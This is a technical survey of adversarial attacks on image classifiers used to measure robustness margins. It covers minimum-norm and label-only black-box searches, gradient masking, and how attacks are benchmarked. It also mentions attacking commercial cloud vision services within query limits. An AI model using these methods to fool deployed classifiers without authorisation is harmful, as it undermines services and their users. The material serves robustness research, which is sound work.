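At the original picture the gradient is (0, −1), so only b appears to matter. DeepFool steps to (0, 2), which is on the boundary, and stops with a perturbation of length 2. The nearest boundary point is about (1.22, 0.5), at a distance of 1.32 from the original picture. Reaching it takes a large change in a, but the slope along a is zero at the start and grows only as a does. DeepFool therefore overestimates the smallest perturbation by about 50%, and its output contains no sign of the error.

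Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep the linearisation but add a pull towards the original picture. Their attack, FAB, computes two projections onto the linearised boundary, one from the current point and one from the original picture, and moves to a weighted average:

x_next = (1 − α)·P(x_current) + α·P(x_original)

The projection P accounts for the pixel range exactly, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. The weight α grows with the current point's distance from the boundary, up to a cap of 0.1 on small images. FAB also oversteps slightly to help it cross the boundary. After each success, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues, following the boundary inwards, whereas DeepFool would have stopped. At the end, FAB uses three forward passes to search the line to the original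 image and remove any excess perturbation.

FAB's first run in the example above also gets stuck, because the gradient always points along the vertical axis. Restarts solve this, each starting at a random point half as far from the original as the best perturbation so far, here a distance of 1. From (0.8, 0.6), without the overstep, one iteration reaches a misclassified point at distance 1.40. The attack then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and linearises again, which reduces the distance to 1.35, and further rounds approach 1.32.

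Each FAB iteration takes three passes through the network. With many classes, computing every gradient is slow and memory-intensive, so for ImageNet Croce and Hein suggest a version that linearises the boundary with one chosen class at a time but counts any wrong label as a success. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. However, it depends on the linear estimate of the boundary. On an MNIST network trained to have provable ℓ∞ robustness, Pintor and colleagues got a median ℓ1 perturbation of 109.4 with FAB and 1.96 with their own attack.

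The attack of Brendel and Bethge (2019) starts on the other side of the boundary, from a picture that the network already assigns to another class. It finds the boundary by bisecting the line between this picture and the original, then moves along the boundary towards the original. It chooses each step by solving a small optimisation problem inside a limited region. The attack gives good results but is slow, and it can't run without a misclassified starting point.

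### Shrinking and growing the radius

A third family separates the direction of the perturbation from its size. DDN, short for "decoupling direction and norm", keeps a radius ε. At each iteration it takes a gradient step towards misclassification and rescales the perturbation to length ε. It then reduces ε for the next iteration if the classifier errs, and increases it otherwise. DDN doesn't need to tune a constant for each image or project onto the decision boundary.

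DDN works only in ℓ2. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. FMN projects the perturbation into the ball of radius ε, so a perturbation shorter than ε can stay shorter, whereas DDN would stretch it to length ε. FMN also uses the difference between logits as its loss, while DDN uses cross-entropy, which is based on probabilities. One iteration of FMN goes as follows.

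- Set the radius. Until the attack has found its first error, ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(δ) / ‖∇m‖_q, the current length plus the linear estimate of what is left. After that, ε becomes ε·(1 − γ) if the current point is misclassified and ε·(1 + γ) if it isn't, and a success never leaves the radius above the best length so far.
- Move the perturbation a distance α down the gradient of m, project it into the ball of radius ε, and clip the pixels to their range.
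- If the classifier errs and the perturbation is the shortest yet, keep it.

Both α and γ fall along a cosine curve during the run. In the experiments, γ started at 0.05 or 0.3 and ended at 0.0001.

To illustrate how the radius works, suppose an image's logit margin at distance s along the search direction is 10 − 4s − 0.5s², which reaches zero at s = 2. Assume that α is large enough for every step to reach the edge of the ball, and that γ starts at 0.3 and barely changes in the first few of 1,000 iterations.

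| Iteration | Radius ε | Logit margin there | Result | Shortest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 4 = 2.50 | −3.13 | wrong label | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 × 0.7 = 1.75 | 1.47 | right label | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 × 1.3 = 2.28 | −1.69 | wrong label | 2.28 |
| 4 | 2.28 × 0.7 = 1.59 | 2.36 | right label | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.59 × 1.3 = 2.07 | −0.42 | wrong label | 2.07 |

After five iterations, the estimate is within 4% of the true value. The attack reduces γ because, if γ stayed at 0.3, the radius would keep jumping back and forth across 2. In a real network, the direction improves at the same time, because between changes of radius the perturbation moves around the ball to wherever m is lowest.

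The first line also shows that the linear estimate saves steps. An attack that started from a radius of 1 and enlarged it by 5% after each failure would need 15 failures to reach 2.

FMN was within 10% of its 1,000-query result after 5 to 631 queries, depending on the network and the norm. Pintor and colleagues write that it rarely needs more than 100 steps, but this slightly overstates its speed, since it took more than 100 queries in 13 of the 56 cases they list. The slow cases were mostly MNIST networks with some form of robust training. Pintor and colleagues suspect the cause is noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which leave the early steps without a useful direction.

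### Letting the search set the constant

The constant c in Carlini and Wagner's attack has an exact counterpart in the theory of constrained optimisation. To minimise ‖δ‖_2² subject to m(δ) ≤ 0, one forms the Lagrangian

‖δ‖_2² + λ·m(δ)

and looks for a point where it is lowest in δ and highest in the multiplier λ, which may not be negative. A primal-dual method does both at once. It moves δ downhill, and it raises λ in proportion to m while the classifier is still right and lowers it once the classifier errs.

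For the linear classifier with a score of 10, the best distance for a given λ is s = 2.5λ. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and increases each round by 0.04 times the remaining score. Over the first four rounds, λ rises to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and s to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each round halves the error, so λ converges to 0.8 and s to 2. The binary search would have to run the whole attack many times to find the same λ.

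Deep networks don't have such a clean saddle point, and the plain Lagrangian method can oscillate. An augmented Lagrangian steadies the search by adding a penalty that grows faster than linearly with the remaining logit margin. ALMA (Rony et al., 2021) applies this to adversarial perturbations and updates the multiplier after every gradient step, without first fully solving the inner problem. It needs a separate multiplier for each image because the right trade-off between distance and logits varies. A drawback of ALMA is that the last iterate may fall just short of the decision boundary, so the attack has to store the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier.

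Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attack, also from 2021, handles the norm with a proximal step. For ℓ1, this step shrinks every change by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, which gradient descent alone almost never does. For ℓ0, the attack has to use a substitute for the count of nonzero changes. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) attribute the attack's weak ℓ0 results to relaxations that leave the smallest changes close to zero but not at zero.

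### Counting changed values with a smooth function

The ℓ0 size jumps from 0 to 1 the moment a value changes, and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47, and a change of 0.003 contributes less than 0.01. The sum is close to the true count when changes are large or negligible. In between, its slope pushes small changes towards zero.

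The σ-zero attack minimises the sum of max(m(δ), 0), a penalty of 1 if the classifier is still right, and the smooth count divided by the number of values in the picture. Because the last term never exceeds 1, a perturbation that fools the classifier always has a lower objective than one that doesn't, however many values it changes. The attack therefore needs no constant to balance the terms.

At each iteration the attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, takes a step, clips the pixels, and then sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises a little whenever the classifier is wrong, which removes more changes, and falls whenever the classifier is right. The thresholding is largely what keeps the number of changed values small. Without it, Cinà and colleagues found that the median number on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 32 to more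 than 3,000 of the 3,072, though nearly all the changes were tiny.

With default settings and 1,000 iterations (2,000 queries), σ-zero had to change a median of 5 values per picture to make an ordinary ImageNet network fail, while FMN had to change 12. The Brendel–Bethge attack, started from misclassified pictures, had to change 7 and took 232 seconds per picture, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

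Part of σ-zero's advantage over FMN comes from tuning. The two groups appear to have tested the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, from Carmon and colleagues. In the newer test, with default settings, FMN changed a median of 26 values and σ-zero changed 11. Pintor and colleagues had already reached a median of 11 with FMN in 2021, on 1,000 pictures, by running it up to 16 times per picture with different settings and keeping the best result. σ-zero's gain is that it reaches this median in one run, but it doesn't show the network to be any weaker than the 2021 measurement did.

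### Getting a margin from a fixed-budget attack

The basic fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in ℓ∞ repeats

δ ← Π_ε(δ + α·sign(∇ loss(x + δ, y)))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss on the true label by moving every value a step α up or down. The projection Π_ε then limits each change to at most ε. The step size matters a good deal, and Croce and Hein tried six before settling on ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1.

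The choice of loss can matter even more. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident. Croce and Hein ran PGD with its usual settings on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured 90.2% robust accuracy. When they divided the logits by a million, which changes no label, robust accuracy under the same attack fell to 12.9%. A larger step size lowered it to 2.5%, and FAB, which needed neither adjustment, lowered it to 0.3%.

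APGD, or Auto-PGD, removes the step size as a choice. It starts with steps of 2ε, adds momentum, and checks at set points whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. APGD is the core of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020 from four members:

- APGD on cross-entropy;
- APGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that divides a difference between logits by another such difference, so that rescaling the network has no effect;
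- FAB, also aimed at particular labels;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

The attacks run in this order, and each runs only on the images for which every earlier attack failed. In the standard version, an image for which every attack fails takes close to 10,000 queries, about half of them for Square Attack.

We can find a margin with any of these attacks by repeating it at different budgets. Suppose a picture's ℓ∞ margin is 5.3/255. We start at 2/255 and double the budget until the attack succeeds, so it fails at 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. We then bisect between 4/255 and 8/255, and the attack succeeds at 6/255, fails at 5/255, succeeds at 5.5/255 and fails at 5.25/255. These seven runs place the margin between 5.25/255 and 5.5/255, and each further run halves the interval.

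The upper end of that interval is a true upper bound on the margin, but the lower end records only that an attack failed there. If the attack failed at 5/255 by bad luck, the bisection would never test below 5/255 again, and the final answer would be too high, with no visible sign of error, however fine the bisection.

Carlini and Wagner already used this kind of search as a baseline for their ℓ∞ attack, searching over ε with an iterated gradient-sign attack that is essentially PGD. On CIFAR-10, the baseline found smaller perturbations on average (0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for their own attack) and ran about ten times faster.

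*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) automates the doubling and bisection for 41 implementations of fixed-budget attacks. It computes the perturbation on one network, the source, and tests it on another, the target, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Each round queries the target once, then shrinks the budget if the attack succeeded and enlarges it if the attack failed. The result is the smallest perturbation that carries over from source to target. Since it fools the target, its size is a valid upper bound on the target's margin, but the bound may be very loose because the perturbation's direction comes from a different network. To measure a classifier whose weights are available, one would use it as both source and target, which reduces the procedure to plain bisection.

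### What a whole curve costs

A minimum-norm attack with 1,000 iterations uses about 2,000 queries per picture and provides the failure rate at every ε. Bisection with seven runs of a 100-iteration PGD uses at most 1,400, but it needs many more when the inner attack has to be strong. With AutoAttack, the four failed budgets in the example above would require nearly 40,000 queries.

Croce and Hein timed PGD and FAB on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to test five thresholds in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. FAB took 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts and 1,209 with 10, and its results apply to every threshold. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, because once the classifier fails on an image at one threshold, that image doesn't need to be tested at larger ones.

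Anyone who needs only ε_q can also use a shortcut that searches over one budget for the whole set instead of bisecting for each picture. Each run attacks every picture at the same budget, which is then raised if the failure rate is below q and lowered otherwise. About seven runs over the set give the median margin to the same precision, but little information about the rest of the curve.

### Some published medians

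Of the original papers, the one by Pintor and colleagues gives the most complete set of medians. They used 1,000 test pictures, counted pictures misclassified from the start as zero, and tuned each attack separately for every picture. Each entry is the smallest median found by any of the attacks they compared. The figures date from 2021 and are outdated, but they give an idea of the sizes involved.

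| Network (2021 results) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 7 | 5.57 | 1.41 | 0.134 |
| MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 8 | 2.95 | 1.23 | 0.330 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 8 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 13 | 8.26 | 0.91 | 0.024 |

On MNIST, the training more than doubled the ℓ∞ median, while the ℓ1 median was only about half that of the ordinary network. (The two networks also differ in design, so training may not account for all of this.)

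The entry of 0.032 is just over 8/255, which implies that at most half the pictures fail at 8/255. But the same paper reports a best evaluation of 44.0% robust accuracy for that network at that budget, so 56% fail. Either all the attacks missed smaller perturbations that cause failure, or the two figures come from different pictures or different versions of the network.

Ordinary ImageNet networks are far more fragile. FMN had a 55.2% success rate on a standard ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ size of 0.0004, which is a tenth of one grey level. Saving the image as an ordinary image file would round away a change that small.

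The older attack papers mostly report means. For their undefended networks, Carlini and Wagner give mean ℓ2 sizes of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 mean includes the roughly 20% of images that the network already misclassified, each counted as zero, and would be about a quarter higher without them. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 figures normally count pixels, whereas Cinà and colleagues count colour values, up to three per pixel, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

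### Which attack to start with

| Norm | First attack | Second attack, from another family |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | DDN or FMN | FAB with restarts, or Carlini–Wagner with thousands of iterations |
| ℓ∞ | FMN with a large first step | Bisection around APGD |
| ℓ1 | FMN | FAB with restarts |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge from misclassified pictures, on a small sample |

The choice between DDN and FMN hardly matters in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. With one setting for all images, their medians differed by at most 0.03 on the three networks that Pintor and colleagues tested. Carlini and Wagner's attack had higher medians on all three, probably because the run was short. It remains useful as a slow second check, since it searches for the boundary differently.

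The case for FMN is stronger in ℓ1. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, again with one setting for all pictures, FMN found a median perturbation size of 4.18, compared with 225.7 for FAB and 49.8 for Brendel–Bethge. Tuning FAB for each picture lowered its median to 3.08, so it is worth trying several settings and restarts when using FAB in ℓ1.

In ℓ∞ the attacks' results mostly agree to within a few thousandths, and bisection around APGD is a good check because its result can be compared directly with leaderboard figures. FMN needs a much larger first step here than in the other norms (the FMN paper tried 10, 100 and 1,000) because it scales its gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1, which makes each of the gradient's thousands of values very small.

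DeepFool is still useful for a first look or for finding a sensible starting budget, but not for a figure that will be quoted. A small trial on images outside the test set is worth the effort, whichever attack is run first. Pintor and colleagues chose FMN's initial step size for ImageNet by trying four values on 20 such images.

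## Searches that use only the classifier's outputs

Gradient-based searches need the network's weights, and they fail when the gradient is missing or misleading. An online image recognition service returns labels but no gradients. Some classifiers include a step with no useful gradient, such as turning every pixel black or white, and others mask their gradients. An attacker can still send such a classifier altered images and observe its outputs, with each query requiring one forward pass. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, while score-based attacks also use the logits or probabilities.

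### Starting from a picture the classifier gets wrong

A label-only search starts far from the original picture, at one the classifier already gets wrong, and moves towards the original. It can't start at the original because small changes there all return the same label, so they don't show which way to move.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first such search that worked on deep ImageNet networks. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk that starts from random pixels. Each step moves the image sideways, in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. Where the decision boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps when far fewer do.

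The walk finds short perturbations, but very slowly. On a ResNet-50, its median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack with default settings. It took 1.2 million forward passes per picture, compared with a total of 32,000 forward and backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 44 for DeepFool. Ten runs on one picture ended in two different places at similar distances, so restarts are worthwhile here too.

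### Estimating the boundary's direction from labels

Boundary Attack throws away every rejected step, although its label shows which side of the boundary the point is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those labels to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. HopSkipJump works like this:

1. Blend the original picture with random noise, and increase the share of noise until the classifier errs.
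2. Bisect the line between this picture and the original, always keeping the end that the classifier gets wrong. At the default precision, this takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 26 for an ImageNet one.
3. Query B random points at a tiny distance δ around the boundary point x, and estimate the normal from their labels.
4. Step along the estimated normal into the misclassified region. In round t the step is the current distance from the original divided by √t, halved until the label is wrong.
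5. Bisect towards the original again, and repeat from step 3.

The estimate in step 3 is

normal ≈ 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄)·u_b

where u_b is a random direction of length 1, φ_b is +1 if the classifier mislabels x + δu_b and −1 if it doesn't, and φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. Directions that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into the misclassified region. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when x isn't exactly on the boundary. B is 100 in the first round and grows with √t.

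The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10 at the original picture shows why stepping away from that picture works. The margin is 2, and a change of (−1.2, −1.6) reaches the nearest boundary point. Suppose the search starts from the misclassified point (−4, 0) and estimates the normal perfectly.

| Round | Boundary point after bisection | Distance | Point after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
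| 1 | (−3.33, 0) | 3.33 | (−5.33, −2.67) |
| 2 | (−2.00, −1.00) | 2.24 | (−2.95, −2.26) |
| 3 | (−1.65, −1.26) | 2.08 | (−2.37, −2.22) |
| 4 | (−1.48, −1.39) | 2.03 | |

Each step turns the line back to the original closer to the perpendicular, so the next bisection meets the boundary at a nearer point.

With real pictures the estimated normal is very poor. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal. For n random points exactly on a noiseless boundary in d dimensions, it comes to

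1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n))

With 100 points, this gives 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image, an error of 82 degrees, and 0.02 for an ImageNet image, an error of 89 degrees. The estimate is still about ten times better aligned than a typical random direction and tends to point to the correct side, so the search can make progress, but it takes many rounds.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000, compared with 2.78 and 0.27 for Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump also has an ℓ∞ version, which steps along the sign of the estimated normal and clips each change during the bisection.

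Some later methods use fewer queries for the bisection. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance. If only one produces an error, that direction is better, so there is no need to locate the exact boundary along either.

### Using the curvature of the boundary

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight bisection with a search along a semicircle. The semicircle's diameter runs from the original picture to the current boundary point, and its plane contains the estimated normal. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original than the current boundary point, so the search can't make the result worse. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the nearest boundary point in that plane, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. In the linear example, one search from (−3.33, 0) would land exactly on (−1.2,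 −1.6). An error in the estimated normal does less harm than in HopSkipJump, because it only tilts the plane.

CGBA is less efficient when the boundary is strongly curved, which Reza and colleagues observed mainly in targeted attacks. Their variant CGBA-H stays closer to the current boundary point on the semicircle, then bisects along a straight line towards the original image.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (CDBA; Sun, 2025) estimates the boundary's curvature during the search. It assumes that the boundary follows a circular arc of unknown curvature from the old boundary point to the one found on the semicircle. Each possible curvature gives a different point nearest the original image, and these points form a curve. A binary search along this curve gives a closer boundary point and an estimate of the curvature. To save queries, CDBA first tests a single point on the curve and finishes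 the ordinary semicircle search if the classifier labels that point correctly.

CDBA's measured gain over CGBA-H is small. Sun ran targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 image pairs and reports mean ℓ2 distances, not medians. After 1,000 queries, the mean was 62.78 for CDBA and 63.91 for CGBA-H, a difference of less than 2%. Both searches were still far from finished. In Reza and colleagues' own targeted tests, CGBA-H's median fell from 56.01 after 1,000 queries to 4.03 after 20,000.

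Any wrong label counts when measuring a margin, so the attack is untargeted, and the boundary is much flatter in that case. On ImageNet, at the smallest distances he measured, Sun found a mean log curvature of −0.67 for untargeted attacks and 2.23 for targeted ones. Plain CGBA is therefore the more natural choice for measuring margins, at least until someone tests CDBA on untargeted attacks.

CGBA also restricts its random directions to smooth, low-frequency patterns, which reduces the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture to 9,408. This helps most at the start. In a test on 100 pictures, the median perturbation size after 1,000 queries was 4.81 with a very strong restriction and 10.49 with a weak one. After 10,000 queries, it was 1.41 with the strong restriction, 1.19 with the weak one, and 0.88 with the default, which lies between them. The strong restriction presumably fell behind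 because the nearest errors need finer patterns.

### How the estimate falls as queries grow

Reza and colleagues ran several untargeted attacks on one ImageNet ResNet-50, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly. The entries are median ℓ2 distances. SurFree also searches along a semicircle but picks random planes without estimating the normal, and Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles to search.

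| Queries per picture | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 6.46 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

HopSkipJump's estimate falls by a factor of 7.5 as the query count rises, although the network and its margins stay the same. CGBA's estimate still drops by almost a third between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, so even 0.59 is probably well above the true median. The ranking also changes, with Triangle Attack finding much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries and much larger ones at 20,000. A decision-based distance reported without a query count could therefore be close to the margin or many times larger.

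These distances are probably not comparable with the usual ℓ2 budgets. Sun mentions dropping normalisation when he ran CGBA, which suggests that Reza and colleagues measured distances on normalised pixel values. Chen and colleagues scaled pixels to between 0 and 1. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they got median HopSkipJump distances of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. With a budget of 3, the network would look fairly robust after 1,000 queries, but the later medians show that more than half of the images fail. HopSkipJump had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

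### Searching with scores

Scores give the search more information than labels do. If a change lowers the logit margin from 10 to 9.7, the label stays the same, but the score shows that the change helped.

An attack can use scores to estimate the gradient numerically, by changing one value in the image at a time and recording how the score changes. A full estimate for an ImageNet picture takes 150,529 queries, so practical attacks use rougher estimates. Brendel and colleagues point out that randomness in the classifier, or a plateau in its scores around the original picture, spoils such estimates.

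Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. In ℓ∞, it starts by adding random vertical stripes that change every value up or down by ε, the largest change allowed. Each iteration picks a random square in the image and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel. If the logit margin falls, the attack keeps the square; otherwise, it restores the old values. The squares start large and shrink during the run. Changing every value by ε suits ℓ∞ because this norm depends only on the largest change to any value.

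Square Attack searches within a fixed limit on perturbation size, so finding a margin requires doubling and bisecting that limit, as with projected gradient descent. If the classifier's score is perfectly flat, it provides no information to guide the search.

### What randomised defences do to the search

Some defences add noise to the image, crop it at random or switch off random units in the network. The same image can then receive different labels on different queries, so the margin needs a new definition. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define it as the distance to the point where another label becomes as likely as the true one.

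Bisection works poorly with random labels, because one wrong label permanently sends the search to the wrong half of the line. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a bisection of 15 queries, the default for an MNIST digit, contains at least one error more than half the time. In an MNIST test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced 5% of the labels at random, which raised HopSkipJump's median distance from 0.006 to 0.022 on their rescaled ℓ2 measure. Replacing 10% raised it to 0.036, even though the network was the same and its margins had therefore not changed.

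PopSkipJump, their modified attack, keeps a running estimate of where the boundary is and how noisy the answers are around it. It chooses the most informative query each time, then calculates how many random points it needs for an equally good estimate of the normal. Its median distance stayed at 0.006 at all three noise levels. It also reached about the same distances on networks with random cropping, dropout or added noise as HopSkipJump did on the undefended network, though a very noisy classifier could require a million queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks. This seems right for the defences they tested, which return a single noisy answer, but it may not hold for defences that take a majority vote over many noisy copies.

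A randomised classifier may also mislabel an image once by chance. The error is evidence for an upper bound on the smallest perturbation only if it recurs when one submits the same image repeatedly.

### When to use these searches

Searches that use only the classifier's outputs may be the only option for a remote service. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, successfully attacked the cloud vision services of Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google. But the number of queries limits what one can measure. Chen and colleagues report that Google allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, a search that uses 20,000 queries per picture takes 11 minutes for one picture and almost eight days for 1,000. The service might also block long runs of similar pictures.

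Another problem is that image files store whole grey levels, and rounding to them erases HopSkipJump's default probes. A probe's length is the current distance divided by d, so at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 picture, each value typically changes by only about 0.0015 of a grey level. After rounding, the service would return the same label almost every time, so the probes need to be much larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that they could enlarge the probes by several orders of magnitude on ordinary networks without making the results worse.

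Decision-based searches also suit classifiers with non-differentiable preprocessing, since they treat the whole pipeline as one function. Their other main use is to check whether a defense works, even when the network's weights are available. Brendel and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that masks gradients. A simple gradient attack failed completely on the distilled networks, but Boundary Attack's median perturbation was only 8% longer than on the undefended network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes "fairly similar", which understates the difference for CIFAR-10, but the distilled networks were clearly not immune to attack.

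Running an output-only attack alongside a gradient attack can help even when gradients work. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled the classifier on 11.0% of the digits after 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for an iterated gradient attack. The best estimate of the smallest perturbation for each image is then the smaller of the distances the two attacks find.

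## Checking how close an attack comes to the true minimum

The smallest distance that any attack finds is only an upper bound on the margin. Suppose an attack returns a median ℓ2 distance of 1.5 on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.2 on another. The first network may have much larger margins, or the attack may work badly on it, and the medians alone don't show which. A few quick tests can expose a weak attack, but an attack that passes them all may still miss the minimum.

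### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when small adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients don't help an attack find them. The gradient may vanish, as it did for PGD on the CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, or it may be steep but point in the wrong direction.

The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10 has a margin of 2. Suppose we add a fine ripple to its score, 0.1·sin(1000a), where a is the change to the first value. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.1, so the margin stays between 1.98 and 2.02. But at the original picture, the slope along a jumps from 3 to 103, and the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary falls from 2 to 0.097. DeepFool's first step is meant to bring the score to zero, but it goes almost entirely along a and lowers the score only from 10 to 9.65. The ripple would barely affect a search that compared scores at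 points a few tenths apart.

Real attacks can fail just as badly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran dozens of them on two CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and one with a defence that obscures gradients. It gives each attack an optimality score, which the sections below define. A score of 100% means the attack matched the shortest known perturbation on every picture. A score near zero means nearly all its perturbations were at least as long as the one needed to fool the most robust picture. The table shows ℓ∞ results, with the software library in brackets.

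| Attack | Success at any size, masked network | Optimality, masked network | Optimality, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (AdvLib) | 100% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| One gradient step, with a search over its length (Foolbox) | 97.4% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 91.8% | 0.9% | 67.0% |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 97.7% |

FAB is among the better attacks on the undefended network but almost useless on the masked one, where a single gradient step does far better. Someone who had run only FAB would have concluded that the masked network was extraordinarily robust. FAB probably fails there because, like DeepFool, it relies on the linear estimate of the distance, while APGD chooses its step length without regard to the gradient's size. On the network with very large logits, PGD failed and FAB worked, so neither attack is reliable on its own.

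Masking isn't always deliberate. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with an accompanying toolkit, cites 2025 work that found masking in networks trained with some settings of TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. It also cites studies of defences that clean a picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. Their apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly.

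### Four tests of an attack

The failure rate should approach 100% as ε grows, because a large enough budget lets an attack replace the whole picture. Cinà and colleagues credit this test to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. The test catches gross faults, such as one in Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack. That attack had a success rate of 5.4% in ℓ2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which already misclassifies about 5% of the test pictures without an attack. It made no backward passes, so the gradient search never began, presumably because the attack lacked a misclassified picture to start from. But the test is easy to pass. FAB had a success rate of 99.9% on the masked network even though its distances were wildly wrong.

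Another test is to double the number of iterations and see whether the median distance falls. Cinà and colleagues treat 1,000 iterations as enough for convergence, citing *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a 2022 paper by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues. That is a reasonable default, though Carlini and Wagner's attack can need several times as many. The longer run has to start from scratch with its own step-size schedule, because attacks such as FMN shrink their steps to almost nothing by the end of a run. This makes the distance level off whether or not the attack has found the minimum.

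A search without gradients has less information than one with them, so it shouldn't find shorter perturbations. If it does so on more than a few pictures, the gradient search is failing, and gradient masking is the first thing to suspect. HopSkipJump found shorter perturbations than an iterated gradient attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network, which suggests such a failure. If the gradient search finds the shorter perturbations, that is much weaker evidence that it works well, because gradient-free searches are so slow that they may run out of queries before beating even a poor gradient attack.

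Restarting the attack from a different point should also change the result little. In the earlier example with the curved boundary, FAB's first run got stuck, and one restart would have revealed this. The test needs many pictures, because several runs on a single picture can all miss the nearer of two boundary points. If each run has a 30% chance of finding it, two runs both miss it 49% of the time, and ten runs all miss it about 3% of the time. Over a few hundred pictures, even two runs per picture show whether results depend on the starting point. Each run needs its full number of iterations, because splitting a fixed number of queries among restarts weakens each run.

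### How AttackBench compares attacks

These tests compare an attack with itself or with one other attack. The published version of *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks with one another. The implementations come from six public libraries and, where available, from the researchers who invented each attack.

The test set is all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and 5,000 ImageNet pictures. There are five CIFAR-10 networks: one undefended, one with a certified defence, one with the masking defence, and two with different forms of adversarial training. Of the four ImageNet networks, one is undefended and three had adversarial training. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations on CIFAR-10, but only 35 on ImageNet, leaving out some that had done badly on the smaller pictures. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments,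 but its own breakdown of 510 and 140 comes to 650.)

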